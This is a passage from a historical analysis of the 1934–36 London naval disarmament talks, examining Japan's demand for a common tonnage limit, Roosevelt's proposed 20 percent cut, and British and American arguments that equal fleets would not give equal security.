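| Ceiling midway between Britain and Japan (982,375) | −203,825 | −219,325 | +219,325 | −203,825 |
| Ceiling at Japan's level (763,050) | −423,150 | −438,650 | 0 | −861,800 |
| Ceiling at half Japan's level (381,525) | −804,675 | −820,175 | −381,525 | −2,006,375 |
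| Cut of 20 percent for each navy | −237,240 | −240,340 | −152,610 | −630,190 |

A ceiling at Britain's level would have raised the permitted total of the three fleets by 14 percent instead of reducing it, with nearly all of the increase going to Japan. The ceiling could have gone higher, because in June the Admiralty had asked for seventy cruisers and, if the other powers kept their submarines, another 50,000 tons of destroyers. With those destroyers added to the British total, a ceiling that met Britain's view of its needs would have let Japan build almost 490,000 tons.

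A common limit at Japan's own level would have cut the three fleets' combined tonnage by more than a quarter, with none of the cut falling on Japan. The United States would have given up 36 percent of its treaty tonnage. The midway figure would still have taken about a sixth of the American allotment and added more than a quarter to the Japanese one.

Saito made the most dramatic offer in December, when he told the Americans that Japan would discard half its navy in return for a common limit. This would have been a large sacrifice, but he was asking the United States and Britain for larger ones. Under a ceiling at half Japan's treaty tonnage, each would have had to give up about 68 percent of its own.

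The offer also looks different alongside the proposal to abolish offensive ships, which would by itself have removed more than half of the Japanese navy. Capital ships, carriers and heavy cruisers made up 504,400 tons, or 66 percent, of Japan's allotment and 840,000 tons, or 71 percent, of the American allotment. Without them, the United States would have had 346,200 tons of light cruisers, destroyers and submarines, Britain 394,900 tons and Japan 258,650 tons.

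Abolishing the heavy ships, the qualitative half of Japan's plan, would have put Japan at 75 percent of the American fleet, above the 70 percent its planners thought it needed, even if the London treaty's remaining allotments had stayed the same. The gap between the two fleets would have fallen from 423,150 tons to 87,550, and Japan could have built up to equality quite cheaply. The abolition would also have deprived the Americans of the ships they would need for a campaign across the Pacific, while leaving Japan the submarines it meant to use against such a campaign.

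### Ships on paper and ships afloat

All of these figures are the tonnages the treaties allowed, and the United States had not used a good part of its allowance. If it had built its permitted heavy cruisers but none of the 240,100 tons of other ships in Britten's bill of 1930, it would have had about 946,000 tons in 1936. That is 36,000 tons below the midway ceiling, which would therefore have required no overall American reduction. A ceiling at Japan's level would have required the United States to give up 183,000 tons of actual ships and 240,000 tons of unbuilt allowance.

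The true loss in October 1934 would have been somewhere between the two sets of figures, because the United States had begun to build towards its treaty limits but was years from reaching them. Davis told the conference of December 1935 that under existing plans his country would not reach its London allotments until 1942. The Americans would therefore have lost least by accepting a common limit early, before they paid for ships they would then have to scrap. For the same reason, Japan had more to gain from an agreement in 1934 than from the same agreement a few years later.

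These sums count a ton in one class as equal to a ton in another, as a global tonnage limit would have done. The American shortfall was not in battleships, so the United States might have scrapped some old ones to use its allowance sensibly, even though its fleet was below the ceiling.

### Roosevelt's 20 percent

Roosevelt had settled on a different plan before the Japanese presented theirs. In a letter of 5 October 1934 he asked Davis to propose to Britain and Japan "a total tonnage reduction of twenty percent below existing Treaty tonnage". If they would not agree, Davis was to try for 15 percent, then 10, then 5. If all of these failed, he was to seek to extend the existing treaties for as long as possible. Davis read the letter aloud at the opening of the 1935 conference, and the text is in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Bingham)*.

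Roosevelt also wrote in the letter that he could not approve a treaty calling for larger navies or submit one to the Senate. A common limit at the British level would have let Japan's navy grow by more than half, so he would have had to reject it even if he had not cared about the ratio.

A 20 percent cut would have left the United States with 948,960 tons, Britain with 961,360 and Japan with 610,440. The American lead over Japan would have narrowed from about 423,000 tons to 339,000, but Japan would still have had 64.3 percent of the American total, because equal percentage cuts do not change the ratio. The smaller cuts Roosevelt would have accepted would have kept the same ratio and left a wider gap in tons than a 20 percent cut. At 5 percent, the American lead would have been 402,000 tons.

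The lead in tons shows roughly how much Japan would have had to build, or the United States to scrap, before the fleets were equal. The ratio matters more for a battle between them, since under Lanchester's rule the weaker fleet's relative strength stays the same if both fleets are cut by a fifth. A 20 percent cut would have reduced the American battle line from fifteen ships to twelve and the Japanese line from nine to about seven. To equalize the lines before the main battle, Japan would have needed to sink five American battleships instead of six, but with a fifth fewer submarines.

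Roosevelt's cut would have reduced the three fleets to a combined 2,520,760 tons. A common upper limit with the same total would have allowed each fleet 840,253 tons. Japan could then have added 77,000 tons, whereas Roosevelt was asking it to give up 153,000. The United States would have lost 346,000 tons instead of 237,000. Japan would have had about 230,000 tons more under the common limit than under Roosevelt's plan.

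The American offer would also have required less sacrifice from the United States than it appeared to. Roosevelt's proposed American fleet of 948,960 tons was almost the same size as the 946,000-ton fleet the United States would have had in 1936 without the ships in Britten's bill. Much of the American reduction would have consisted of ships not yet built, although the United States would have had to retire some battleships if the cut applied to each class separately. If Japan had built up to its limits, it would have had to scrap 153,000 tons of ships in service. The offer could still have been sincere. Hall describes Roosevelt as looking for a "simple platform" that would show his desire for disarmament at home and abroad, and in June Roosevelt had suggested spreading the cut over ten years. But Japan had little reason to find the offer attractive, since it would have given up ships and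 kept the ratio it objected to.

### Whether Japan meant to build

A common limit would have given Japan the right to an equal fleet without obliging it to build one. If the limit had been set at Britain's level, Japan could have added up to 438,650 tons, enough for twelve battleships of the largest size the Washington treaty allowed.

Japanese officials repeatedly said that Japan would leave all or most of its allowance under the common upper limit unused. Hirota told Neville in September that Japan did not intend to build a navy equal to the British or the American. In December, in the note giving notice to end the Washington treaty, Saito said Japan had "no intention whatever to proceed to naval aggrandisement". A spokesman for the delegation was more explicit in January 1936, when he said "We do not want, and do not mean, to build up" to the British and American level (Papers Past's *Naval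 Crisis*).

There are good reasons to believe them, at least about the near future. Grew, who did not favor the Japanese claim, described it in December 1934 as a demand for parity "in principle if not in fact", and his figures for the Japanese budget also support this view. Saito said in a speech in Philadelphia that the ratio involved a "question of prestige", according to Papers Past's *No Ratios*. If Japan wanted prestige, it could have gained it from the text of a treaty without building any new ships.

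The assurances were conditional, however. The spokesman of January 1936 added that Japan would not start a competition unless others created one, and complained in the same statement that the United States was causing uneasiness in Japan by building up to its treaty limits. On this reading, Japan would stay below the common upper limit as long as the United States did not build up to its own limits.

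*The Naval Conversations*, a 1934 editorial in the Otago Daily Times, argued that Japan would apparently not mind if Britain, with its scattered empire, built up to the ceiling while Japan stayed below it. But if the United States did the same, Japan would not be satisfied and would have to build to the ceiling too. The editorial was written in New Zealand from press reports, without special knowledge of Japanese policy, but its reasoning fits the Japanese navy's doctrine of measuring Japan's needs against the American fleet. A common limit gave the United States the same right to build as Japan. If the United States used that right, Japan could stay below the ceiling only by accepting the inferiority it had refused to accept by treaty.

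The assurances were also relevant only to a high ceiling, under which Japan would have had to spend money to become equal. Japan was asking for a low one. At 763,050 tons or less, the United States and Britain would have come down to Japan's level by scrapping ships, and Japan would have had an equal fleet without building anything. The American and British governments therefore had to judge the plan mainly by the fleets it would leave them, however honest Japan's intentions were. The United States also opposed giving Japan even the right to parity. Before the 1935 conference, Secretary of State Cordell Hull, in *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation*, instructed Davis to refuse any treaty that permitted Japan "to achieve or approach parity".

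### The missing number

The Japanese delegates did not name the level of the common limit, and their talks with the Americans stalled over this almost at once. By the end of October, newspapers were reporting that the Japanese had refused an American proposal for a small committee of experts because they would not discuss details until the others accepted the principle of equality. The Americans answered that they could not discuss equality until they knew exactly what the word meant. The Japanese were apparently less strict with the British. The Dominion reported that the British and Japanese delegations had referred some technical matters to a joint sub-committee of naval experts, which met at the Admiralty the same afternoon.

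By then Japanese officials had suggested several levels without committing to any. Shimomura had spoken of Japan's existing total. Hirota had mentioned a freeze on what each navy had on 1 January 1937, which would not have produced equality. In December Saito offered to discard half the fleet. Tokyo may not have agreed on a figure, since it had had trouble agreeing on everything else. It may also have withheld a figure as a tactic, since a government that had accepted equality in principle would find it harder to reject any particular level afterwards.

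Nobody said how many tons the special adjustment would be or who would qualify for it. In November there were rumours in London that Japan would accept a ratio of 5:4:4, with Britain ahead and the United States and Japan equal. If Britain had kept its existing allotment, the other two would have had 961,360 tons each. The Japanese delegation denied the rumours and, according to Papers Past's *Naval Arms*, also denied that it would recognise a larger navy for Britain than for Japan or the United States. That seems to leave room for only a very small adjustment for British vulnerability, if any.

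The Japanese had not settled which navies the limit would cover. Saito spoke of the United States, Britain and Japan. In Davis's account of 1936, no "contracting power" could exceed the limit, and France and Italy also took part in the 1936 conference. Hall puts the French fleet of 1934, built and building, at about 700,000 tons, including ships past the treaty age limits. A common limit at Japan's level would have allowed Britain only about 63,000 tons more than France already had, and France and Italy could each have claimed the right to build up to the same limit.

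These gaps mattered more because the plausible ceilings varied so widely. A limit at half of Japan's allotment and one at Britain's level differed by 820,000 tons, more than the tonnage of the whole Japanese navy. Under the lower limit, the United States would have lost two-thirds of its permitted fleet, while under the higher one it could have kept every ship it had as Japan built more.

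## Why Washington and London said equal fleets would not give equal security

The American and British governments could reject the common upper limit without knowing what it would be, because their main objection applied to any limit. They argued that the three countries' situations differed so much that equal fleets would not make them equally secure. This argument fit Britain's situation better than America's, and the Japanese had a good reply to part of it.

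### The American argument

Davis made the case publicly on 6 December 1934, at a luncheon given by American correspondents in London. According to Time, he asked whether the equilibrium of the Washington treaties would continue or be upset, and warned that abandoning their principles would bring insecurity, suspicion and "costly competition, with no real advantage to any nation". The correspondents took "costly competition" as a threat to outbuild Japan. Three weeks later, on the day Japan gave notice, Hull (1934) said in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* that the United States stood for absolute equality in security, but that disarmament could not rest on equal armaments for all nations "regardless of their varying and different defensive needs".

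Davis gave the fullest version of the argument on 15 January 1936, in his statement rejecting Japan's plan at the London conference. He began with a principle all the delegations accepted, that a treaty should make its members equally secure. He defined equal security as "superiority of defense in each country's own waters", so that each country could beat off an attack at home. Warships provide only part of that defence. The rest comes from armies, air forces and fortifications, distance from other powers, the length of communications, the shape of the coast, and the number and remoteness of a country's possessions and duties. Davis said governments could change some of these conditions, but not geography. Since the conditions differ between countries, navies must differ too if countries are to be equally secure. With an equal fleet, a country that was naturally easy to defend would have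 far more strength than its defence required.

Davis stated the conclusion more bluntly to a Senate committee that May, saying that because the countries' needs and vulnerability differed, "naval parity would give to Japan naval superiority" (*Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, 1936).

Equal numbers of capital ships could give Japan superiority in the Pacific. Under the 1930 treaty, Britain and the United States had fifteen each and Japan had nine. If Britain kept five in Europe, it could send ten against Japan's nine, and under Lanchester's square law a fight to the finish would leave about four British ships afloat. If Japan also had fifteen, Britain's ten would face all fifteen, and about eleven Japanese ships would be left. The results are the same for an American fleet with five ships in the Atlantic and ten in the Pacific. Each pair in the table gives the number of British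 or American ships free to face Japan, then the number of Japanese ships.

| Ships kept in Europe or the Atlantic | Treaty fleets (15 and 9) | Parity at 15 | Parity at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 v 9 | 15 v 15 | 9 v 9 |
| 3 | 12 v 9 | 12 v 15 | 6 v 9 |
| 5 | 10 v 9 | 10 v 15 | 4 v 9 |
| 6 | 9 v 9 | 9 v 15 | 3 v 9 |

Under the treaty ratios, Britain or the United States could keep six battleships outside the Pacific and still match Japan there, but with equal fleets, keeping even one elsewhere would leave it weaker. The low common limit Japan wanted would have made the problem worse, unless European navies shrank as well.

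The United States did not really have a divided fleet in 1934. Most of its ships had been in the Pacific since 1932, it faced no hostile fleet in the Atlantic, and it could move ships between the oceans through the Panama Canal. Its case therefore depended more on distance, but a Japanese fleet crossing the Pacific would have had to travel just as far.

The Japanese navy's rule of thumb, that an attacker had to be at least 50 percent larger than the defender, gives a rough test. By that rule, seven of the United States' fifteen battleships could have held American waters against Japan's nine, leaving eight. If Japan also had fifteen, the United States would have needed eleven to hold the same waters, leaving four for the Atlantic. Parity would have left California and probably Hawaii reasonably safe. But the United States would have lost any prospect of fighting successfully near Japan, since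 by the same rule it would have needed 23 battleships to attack fifteen.

The United States had possessions to defend in the western Pacific, which made Davis's definition of equal security difficult to apply. The Philippines lie across a strait from Formosa, then a Japanese colony. An American fleet strong enough to protect Manila would also have been strong enough to threaten Formosa. The two navies could not both be superior in those waters, so no pair of fleets could have given both countries equal security as Davis defined it.

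### The British case

Britain, unlike the United States, had long faced the problem of a divided fleet. As Hall recounts, it brought ships home from distant stations before 1914 because of the growing German navy, and relied on its alliance with Japan to protect its interests in East Asia. When war came, Japan quickly removed the German forces from China and the Pacific and began protecting British supplies there and in the Indian Ocean. After the Battle of Jutland, the British cabinet considered asking Japan to send battleships to British waters. Britain gave up the alliance in the Washington settlement, so by 1934 it needed enough ships to defend its Asian possessions by itself, most likely against Japan.

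Germany was also rearming. In the *Anglo German Naval Agreement* (1935), signed that June, Britain accepted a German fleet of up to 35 percent of its own total strength. If Britain had fifteen capital ships, Germany could build about five. The five ships that Britain keeps in Europe in the example would only have matched these, with none left over for Italy. Germany was still years from having those ships, and Britain had rejected Japan's plan well before signing the agreement, so the agreement strengthened the British case but cannot have been the original reason for it. Under a common limit of nine capital ships, Germany's 35 percent would have been about three. Britain would have needed three ships to match them, leaving six to face Japan's nine.

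Lord Monsell, the head of the Admiralty, put more weight on trade when he answered the Japanese on 15 January 1936. According to Papers Past's *Impasse Reached*, he said that counting ships meant little without considering how remote a navy's bases and how vulnerable its communications were, and where its supplies came from. A country with worldwide responsibilities had to spread ships along its sea routes, so it needed more of them than a country that could keep its whole navy near home. The Admiralty had therefore asked for seventy cruisers in 1934, when the treaty allowed the Empire fifty.

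The Americans did not accept this reasoning when the British applied it to them. In June 1934 their delegation found the British cruiser proposal so unacceptable that it advised against technical talks on that basis, according to the State Department's summaries, and Davis recommended a strong stand against it. Six months later he and Hull used a very similar argument about unequal needs against Japan.

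The Dominions, the self-governing countries of the Empire, also objected. Papers Past's *Naval Powers* reports a speech in which Sir James Parr said that New Zealand depended entirely on the British navy and that the Japanese plan would cut the Empire's forces by about 40 percent, to below Japan's existing strength. A 40 percent cut in treaty tonnage would have left the Empire with about 721,000 tons, 42,000 less than Japan was then allowed. Parr may have exaggerated, since Japan had never named a figure, but British officials also said that month that Japan wanted every navy reduced to Japan's level or slightly below. Australia, Canada, South Africa and India opposed the plan too. The Irish Free State's delegate gave no opinion on its merits but asked whether each member of the Commonwealth would be entitled to build up to the common limit, since his own country would then have the same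 theoretical right. The Japanese plan did not say whether the Empire counted as one navy or several.

Monsell also rejected the theory "that naval needs are purely relative", under which Japan had to measure its needs against the largest fleet that could be sent against it, meaning the entire British or American navy. He replied that no government could strip its other territories of essential defences to concentrate its whole fleet in distant waters. This was a convincing forecast of British behaviour, especially after the agreement with Germany. But the British were strengthening Singapore, and their admirals had wanted since 1921 to be able to match the Japanese fleet in the Far East, so a Japanese planner could not safely assume that only a few ships would come. Monsell was asking Japan to trust how Britain would use its fleet, although Britain was unwilling to rely on Japan's assurances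 that it would stay below a common limit.

His better argument concerned the Washington treaty's freeze on bases, which he called the best guarantee of security in the parts of the Pacific that concerned Japan. The freeze would end with the treaty. The Americans had already made a similar point on 1 November 1934, when they urged the Japanese delegation to consider what would follow if Japan ended the treaty. For Japan, an extra battleship or two would not have made up for an American base at Guam.

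### France and Italy

France objected on much the same grounds as Britain. According to the Evening Post's *Parity Wanted* (1935), France thought the powers' strategic requirements differed too much for parity to work. Monsell had warned that a limit applied to every country might encourage those with small navies to build up to it, however few their resources and duties. That prospect was particularly awkward for France because of Germany. Papers Past's *Naval Position*, written before the powers had declared their positions, noted that France had been unwilling to concede Germany equality in arms without stronger guarantees of its own security. If Germany had joined a treaty with a single limit, it could have claimed the same tonnage as everyone else instead of 35 percent of the British total.

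Italy left a less detailed record of its reasons. Like France, it refused in late 1934 to join Japan in denouncing the Washington treaty. By January 1936, people close to the conference were saying that every other delegation had found the Japanese plan unacceptable.

France and Italy opposed the common upper limit, but like Japan they also wanted to be rid of the ratios. Davis told the Senate committee that Britain and the United States were the only powers at the conference willing to renew the existing limits and ratios. The authoritative French reaction to Japan's notice, quoted in Papers Past's *Full Security*, was that France had never been enthusiastic about the treaty and would not have denounced it, but now that someone else had, "so much the better".

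### What Japan answered

The Japanese Foreign Office had addressed the point about distance in its statement of December 1934, arguing that the "extraordinary development" of warships, aircraft and other weapons meant the existing treaties no longer gave Japan security. This argument had some merit. Aircraft carriers were experimental in 1922, when the powers agreed on 60 percent, but by 1934 they were regular parts of the fleets. A margin that was adequate when only battleships could threaten Japan might not be adequate when an approaching fleet could launch bombers from far out at sea.

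Longer ranges put Hawaii and Australia within easier reach of Japan's fleet, just as they put Japan within easier reach of a fleet based in Hawaii. In December 1941, Japanese carriers crossed the ocean to attack. The treaties did not limit land-based bombers, which favoured the country with more airfields near the fighting. Off the coast of Japan, that would usually be Japan. Technical change was a reason to renegotiate the 1922 figures, and perhaps to give Japan the 70 percent it had long wanted, but it was not a reason to choose equality in particular.

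Ambassador Saito gave a stronger answer in a speech reported in Papers Past. People often said that the ratio gave Japan equality of defence in its home waters, he said, but this assumed "that the American navy would fight in the western Pacific", and never that the Japanese would fight in the eastern Pacific. By his argument, the balance the Americans were defending made sense only if their fleet went to Japan. Davis had objected to any country having a fleet larger than its defence required. By the Japanese navy's rule of thumb, the United States already had such a fleet, with about eight more battleships than it needed to protect its own waters from Japan.

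Fifteen battleships were also 67 percent more than nine, so by the same rule they were enough to attack Japan. If fourteen reached Japan, they would still have been enough, while thirteen would have fallen just short and nine would have equalled the Japanese fleet. Davis's claim that the ratio left Japan superior in its own waters therefore depended on the Americans losing the use of more than six ships, or the equivalent in fighting power, on a voyage of several thousand miles without a major base at the end. That was quite possible, but nobody had tested it, and a Japanese admiral could reasonably refuse to rely on it for the country's defence. But by his own doctrine, ten or eleven battleships would have removed the danger, and Japan was asking for the right to fifteen.

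Saito added that no one had ever thought Japanese equality would make the United States or the British Empire anxious about their safety, but Hull, Monsell and Parr clearly thought it would. Yamamoto had given a reason for Saito's view in October 1934, when he told reporters that the British Empire was a unit so wealthy that no country could menace it (interview in Papers Past). Wealth would have helped greatly in a long war, since Britain and the United States could build ships faster than Japan, but it would have done little for Hong Kong or Singapore in the first few months.

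Japan's complaint about rank was harder to answer with calculations. The Foreign Office called the inferior ratio "detrimental to our national prestige" and predicted "permanent and profound discontent" among the Japanese people. Hull replied that the treaties were voluntary and had not infringed any government's sovereign rights. That was true, and Japan was legally free to leave. But if the ratio followed from geography, as the Americans argued, Japan would remain third for as long as it stayed in the treaties, however rich or cooperative it became.

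Britain and the United States had also been willing to ignore differing needs when their own rank was in question, and Japan was asking them to do so again. Britain had far more trade and territory to protect, so on Davis's principles it should have had the larger navy, but the treaties gave the two countries equal battle fleets. Hall argues that the word "parity" allowed Britain to yield naval supremacy to the United States with little friction and without fully recognising it.

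Japan wanted more than a courtesy, however. In late November 1934 Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, told Davis about his talks with Ambassador Matsudaira. According to the minutes, published by the U.S. Department of State, Japan would not be satisfied with "shadow without substance" and still wanted a common upper limit. A change of wording might have settled a grievance about rank alone, but the Japanese also wanted the tonnage, or at least the right to it, so the American and British objections to an equal fleet applied in full.

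### Whether any warship is defensive

The other half of Japan's plan was to limit offensive ships, which required the delegates to agree on which ships were offensive. Admiral Nagano, who presented Japan's case at the 1935–36 conference, had proposed a dividing line at the Geneva disarmament conference a few years earlier. According to Time's *International Japanese Plan*, he wanted to abolish aircraft carriers and flight decks on capital ships, scrap long-range submarines but keep short-range ones for coastal defence, make each type of surface warship smaller, and reduce the maximum calibre of naval guns to 14 inches.

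Most of these proposals used reach to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones. A small submarine can defend a harbour but cannot cruise off an enemy's coast thousands of miles away. Nagano's version was fairly consistent, because Japan would have given up its own carriers and long-range submarines. By 1934 the Japanese were treating submarines in general as defensive, although Admiral Suetsugu planned to use them in the central Pacific, a use that was offensive by Nagano's earlier test. People close to the London conference cited the exemption for submarines as a sign that Japan had designed its plan to suit its own needs.

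In January 1936 Davis rejected the distinction, saying that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive "depends entirely upon the use that is made of it". That goes too far, since a vessel that cannot leave coastal waters is of little use for attacking another continent. The Washington treaty had frozen bases in the western Pacific but not in Hawaii or Japan for a related reason, that a dock near another country's shores was more threatening than one at home.

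For these three navies, range was a poor test of whether a ship was offensive or defensive. An American ship with the range to defend the Philippines could also attack Japan, and so could a British ship sent to defend Hong Kong. Japan's possessions were much closer together, so it could defend most of them with short-range ships. A ban on long-range ships would have applied equally to all three navies, but only Japan could still have defended most of its territory.

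### Treaty rights in China

The argument over home waters left out much of what Britain and the United States wanted their fleets for. At the Washington conference, the powers had also signed the Nine-Power Treaty, which bound them to respect China's territorial integrity and the "Open Door", or equal trading access to China for all countries. According to Time, Japan had received its place as third naval power in return for these promises. The Spectator (1934) likewise held that the 1922 naval limits had been possible only because the governments reached political agreements at the same time. Japan had since taken Manchuria. By the December 1935 conference, The Spectator (1935) called the violation of some of those agreements an ill omen for the talks.

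The negotiators mostly avoided political questions about the Far East. The Otago Daily Times' *Naval Problems* (1934) reported that Japan's delegates had instructions to keep these questions out of the preliminary talks, and cited the Manchester Guardian's view that nobody could consider Japan's defensive theory apart from its policy in Asia. That August The Spectator had complained that Japan was announcing, "without any visible warrant", that Britain and America had agreed to exclude political questions from the coming conference. Japan had some basis for the claim, since the State Department's summaries show that in June Davis had told Matsudaira that both governments wished to avoid political questions in the preliminary talks.

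In a telegram at the end of December 1934, later published by the U.S. Department of State, Davis wrote that Japan had a legal right to denounce the naval treaty and that "the illegal thing she did was to violate the Nine Power Treaty", but that the delegation was not dealing with that side of the Pacific problem for the moment. His public statement of January 1936 was more guarded. He said that a state of non-aggression already existed among the signatories of the naval treaties, which was accurate only because China had not signed them. But he also cited the situation "in the Far East, in Europe and in Africa" in refusing any change that would reduce America's relative security, so the American case included Japan's recent conduct as well as geography.

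The ratios had done little to protect China, and no outside power had intervened when Japan seized Manchuria. At most, the ratios kept it possible for the United States or Britain to fight in East Asia later. Other countries valued that possibility too. In November 1934 the American chargé in the Netherlands, which ruled the East Indies, reported that the Dutch saw Anglo-American cooperation as their best safeguard against Japanese aggression.

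*Naval Position* judged that neither Britain nor the United States was willing to tacitly allow the partition of China. To prevent it by force, they would have needed a fleet that could win a battle close to Japan, and the Japanese navy regarded any such fleet as a threat. Equal fleets would have left Britain and the United States little chance of winning that battle, even if every country's home waters stayed safe.

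## The failed compromise, the denunciation and the walkout, November 1934 to January 1936

In the autumn of 1934 the British and American governments agreed that Japan should not have the right to an equal fleet, but disagreed about whether to offer it something else. The British wanted to find out how much of the demand was about status, since words might satisfy that part. The Americans thought that any offer would reward Japan for threatening to end the Washington treaty.

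At first it was unclear how firm the threat was. While travelling through the United States in October, Yamamoto announced that Japan intended to denounce the treaty. Matsudaira then told Simon, the foreign secretary, not to take this too literally, as the question would arise only if the talks failed. Davis passed this on to Washington. On 29 October Matsudaira told the Americans that Japan would definitely give notice before the end of the year. This fits what the Japanese government had decided on 7 September, before the talks began.

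### Equality in the preamble

On 31 October Davis told the Japanese delegates that he found it hard to see how a smaller navy could hurt a country's prestige, and compared the American army with the much larger Japanese one. But the United States chose to keep a small army, whereas a treaty required Japan to keep a smaller navy than the United States and Britain.

Simon took the complaint about prestige more seriously. On 1 November he told Davis that he had been more forthcoming with Matsudaira than before, to learn Japan's real motives. He said there might be a way out if a face-saving formula would satisfy Japan, but Britain would refuse if Japan wanted to change the relative strengths. By 8 November the British had put a formula to the Japanese, according to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. A new treaty would acknowledge in its preamble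 that all the parties had equal sovereign rights. It would also set a maximum building programme for each navy, based on existing levels.

Under the British formula, each government would have declared the ships it meant to build over the next few years, and the treaty would no longer have set ratios. The tonnages in the 1922 and 1930 treaties had made it obvious that Japan was allowed 60 or 70 percent of the American figure. The declared programmes would have kept the three fleets in roughly the same proportions, but the Japanese government could have told its public that the ratio had gone while the Admiralty continued to plan on it.

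In mid-November the British described to the Americans three possible responses to the coming denunciation. The powers could negotiate a new treaty that kept all the Washington principles behind a face-saving device, make no commitments for the time being, or try to save as much as possible of the two existing treaties. The diplomats called the British search for a compromise the "middle course".

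Simon reported Japan's answer on 23 November. Matsudaira appreciated the effort, but Japan still wanted a common upper limit. He was sure that Japan would never build up to that limit, and said that agreement on the principle would make "a tremendous difference" there. He did not think his government could accept building programmes fixed by contract, but he left open whether it might declare a programme without promising to keep to it. Such a declaration would have given the other navies an idea of what to expect, but would not have limited construction.

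Simon also asked how much of the Washington settlement Japan wanted to keep. Speaking unofficially, Matsudaira was "quite certain" that it would favour continuing the non-fortification clause. He added, apparently as a message from Hirota, that Japan would continue the Four-Power Treaty on Pacific possessions. On these terms Japan would have kept its main gain in 1922, the freeze on bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong, without the ratio it had accepted in return. Matsudaira did not favour limiting only the size and guns of ships, because without limits on numbers Japan might need to stay free to choose its types of ship.

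The two governments also discussed a non-aggression pact, which Hirota had occasionally suggested. The British seriously considered the idea, partly because it might help restrain the Japanese navy. But Simon told the Japanese that Britain could not sign one without the United States, or without knowing that the members' policies would not provoke aggression. He asked whether Japan would give complete assurances about Chinese independence and the Open Door. Davis had instructions to listen without showing particular interest. Washington wanted any such pact to include China and at least four other powers, define aggression, and restrict the use of force on another country's territory. Japan, which had taken Manchuria from China three years earlier, was unlikely to sign on those terms.

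### "Nothing in their pockets"

Hull explained his opposition to the middle course in a telegram to Davis on 22 November, which the State Department published as *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis)*. He argued that beginning at once on a substitute treaty would concede Japan's main demand, the end of the ratios, before Japan had conceded anything. It would also suggest that the British, and perhaps the Americans, were "unduly perturbed" by Japan's determination. He wanted both governments to stop showing concern, so that the Japanese would have to denounce the treaty "solely on their own responsibility".

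Hull expected Japan to ask for new talks within a reasonably short time after that, and he thought limitation would have better prospects if Japan had to request them. If Japan did not ask, the existing limits would still run for two years, long enough for the Americans to revise their plans. Hull was wrong, and in July 1935 the Japanese foreign minister told Grew that it would be much better to leave the matter alone unless there was a definite prospect of a treaty that year.

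Davis put Hull's view to MacDonald, Simon and Robert Craigie, a senior Foreign Office official, at the House of Commons on 23 November. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation in the Prime Minister's Office* (1934), he said the most important thing was that the Japanese negotiators leave "with nothing in their pockets". If they took anything home, the militarists would feel that they had both got rid of a treaty they disliked and won a diplomatic victory.

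MacDonald disagreed. He thought the Japanese did not need concessions and merely wanted to show that Yamamoto had stood his ground to the end. Craigie worried that a public Anglo-American front would weaken the moderates in Tokyo. Their best argument was that a complete break would drive Britain and the United States together, and they could not use it once this had visibly happened. Davis and Craigie both assumed that moderates could still affect naval policy. That was doubtful by November 1934, because Ōsumi had already retired many of the senior officers who had supported the treaties.

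Public opinion pulled the two governments in opposite directions. Some American newspapers implied that Davis was staying in London to make concessions, with the British as mediators. MacDonald had already had to deny talk of "intense secret activity" between the British and the Japanese, in a statement of 12 November reported in *Britain and Japan*. Simon had to persuade British voters that Japan had received every reasonable chance, and he did not want them to blame his government for "bringing the house down". A strong body of British opinion favoured an understanding with Japan because the United States would give no guarantee of help. Davis thought that view shortsighted, but he could not offer the guarantee.

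Simon said that Britain and the United States differed only on method. This was fair as far as fleet size was concerned, since neither government was willing to let Japan improve its relative strength. Davis joked that Japan had already plucked several feathers from the Washington bird, and MacDonald replied that the fowl was already in the pot.

Over the next fortnight the Americans tried to ensure that Japan would gain nothing from denouncing the treaty and would be blamed for it. On 1 December Hull asked whether the British could respond to some new Japanese proposals, so that the United States would not appear to be the only opponent. On 5 December Davis told the Japanese that the Americans would treat denunciation as the end of the talks. His delegation had the impression that Japan would consider a temporary arrangement for the treaty's last two years, with more talks later.

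President Roosevelt was in less of a hurry than Hull to end the talks. On 7 December, according to the State Department's summary, he wrote that the talks would be worth continuing until 31 December if necessary, since this would leave the onus of denouncing the treaty on the Japanese. According to the World War II Multimedia Database, the Americans would look obstructive if they refused to join in discussing a compromise, but the public would blame them for the failure if they walked out.

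### The building programmes for 1937–1942

The British went on discussing numbers with the Japanese. On 11 December Davis reported that the two sides were considering their building programmes for 1937 to 1942 as a possible basis for a treaty, and that the British wanted to know the American programme. The next day Hull refused to discuss it. The World War II Multimedia Database gives figures for a tentative Anglo-Japanese schedule that the negotiators planned to take home to their governments.

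| New construction, 1937–1942 | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 6 | 2 |
| Aircraft carriers | 2 | 0 |
| Heavy cruisers | 0 | 0 |
| Light cruisers (tons) | 131,000 | 60,000 |
| Destroyers (tons) | 37,500 | 60,000 |
| Submarines (tons) | 17,500 | 60,000 |

If each capital ship displaced the permitted 35,000 tons, Britain would have built 396,000 tons and Japan 250,000, excluding the carriers. Japan's total would have been 63 percent of Britain's, almost exactly the ratio the 1922 and 1930 treaties had allowed it across all classes. Including the two carriers would have lowered that percentage. Japan would have built more than three times as much submarine tonnage as Britain, which suited its plan to wear down an approaching fleet, but only a third as many battleships. The effect on the fleets as a whole would also have depended on which old ships each navy retired.

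The database does not give its source for these figures, and it notes that Matsudaira and Yamamoto refused to take responsibility for the Japanese ones. The State Department's summaries confirm that the two sides discussed programmes for these years, but not that they agreed on any. The schedule is therefore fair evidence that naval experts could draft a compromise, but it does little to show that the Japanese government would have signed one. Matsudaira had already said in November that the government would probably refuse a binding programme.

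Admiral William Standley, the chief of naval operations and Davis's naval colleague in London, learned of the schedule from Yamamoto and from Admiral Chatfield, the head of the Royal Navy. According to the World War II Multimedia Database, Standley told Chatfield that American plans for the same years "very nearly matched" the programme Chatfield had shown him. If so, the Americans were refusing to discuss a British programme much like their own. But Hull objected to bargaining under the threat of denunciation, and the similarity between the plans would not have changed that.

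### The notice of 29 December 1934

Japan could denounce the treaty alone but did not want to. In a private talk in November, Matsudaira asked Simon whether Japan really had to act alone, since everyone now knew that the notice was coming. Simon answered that the treaty did not require notice that year, that the end of December was only the earliest date that counted, and that Britain would not join in a step it thought premature.

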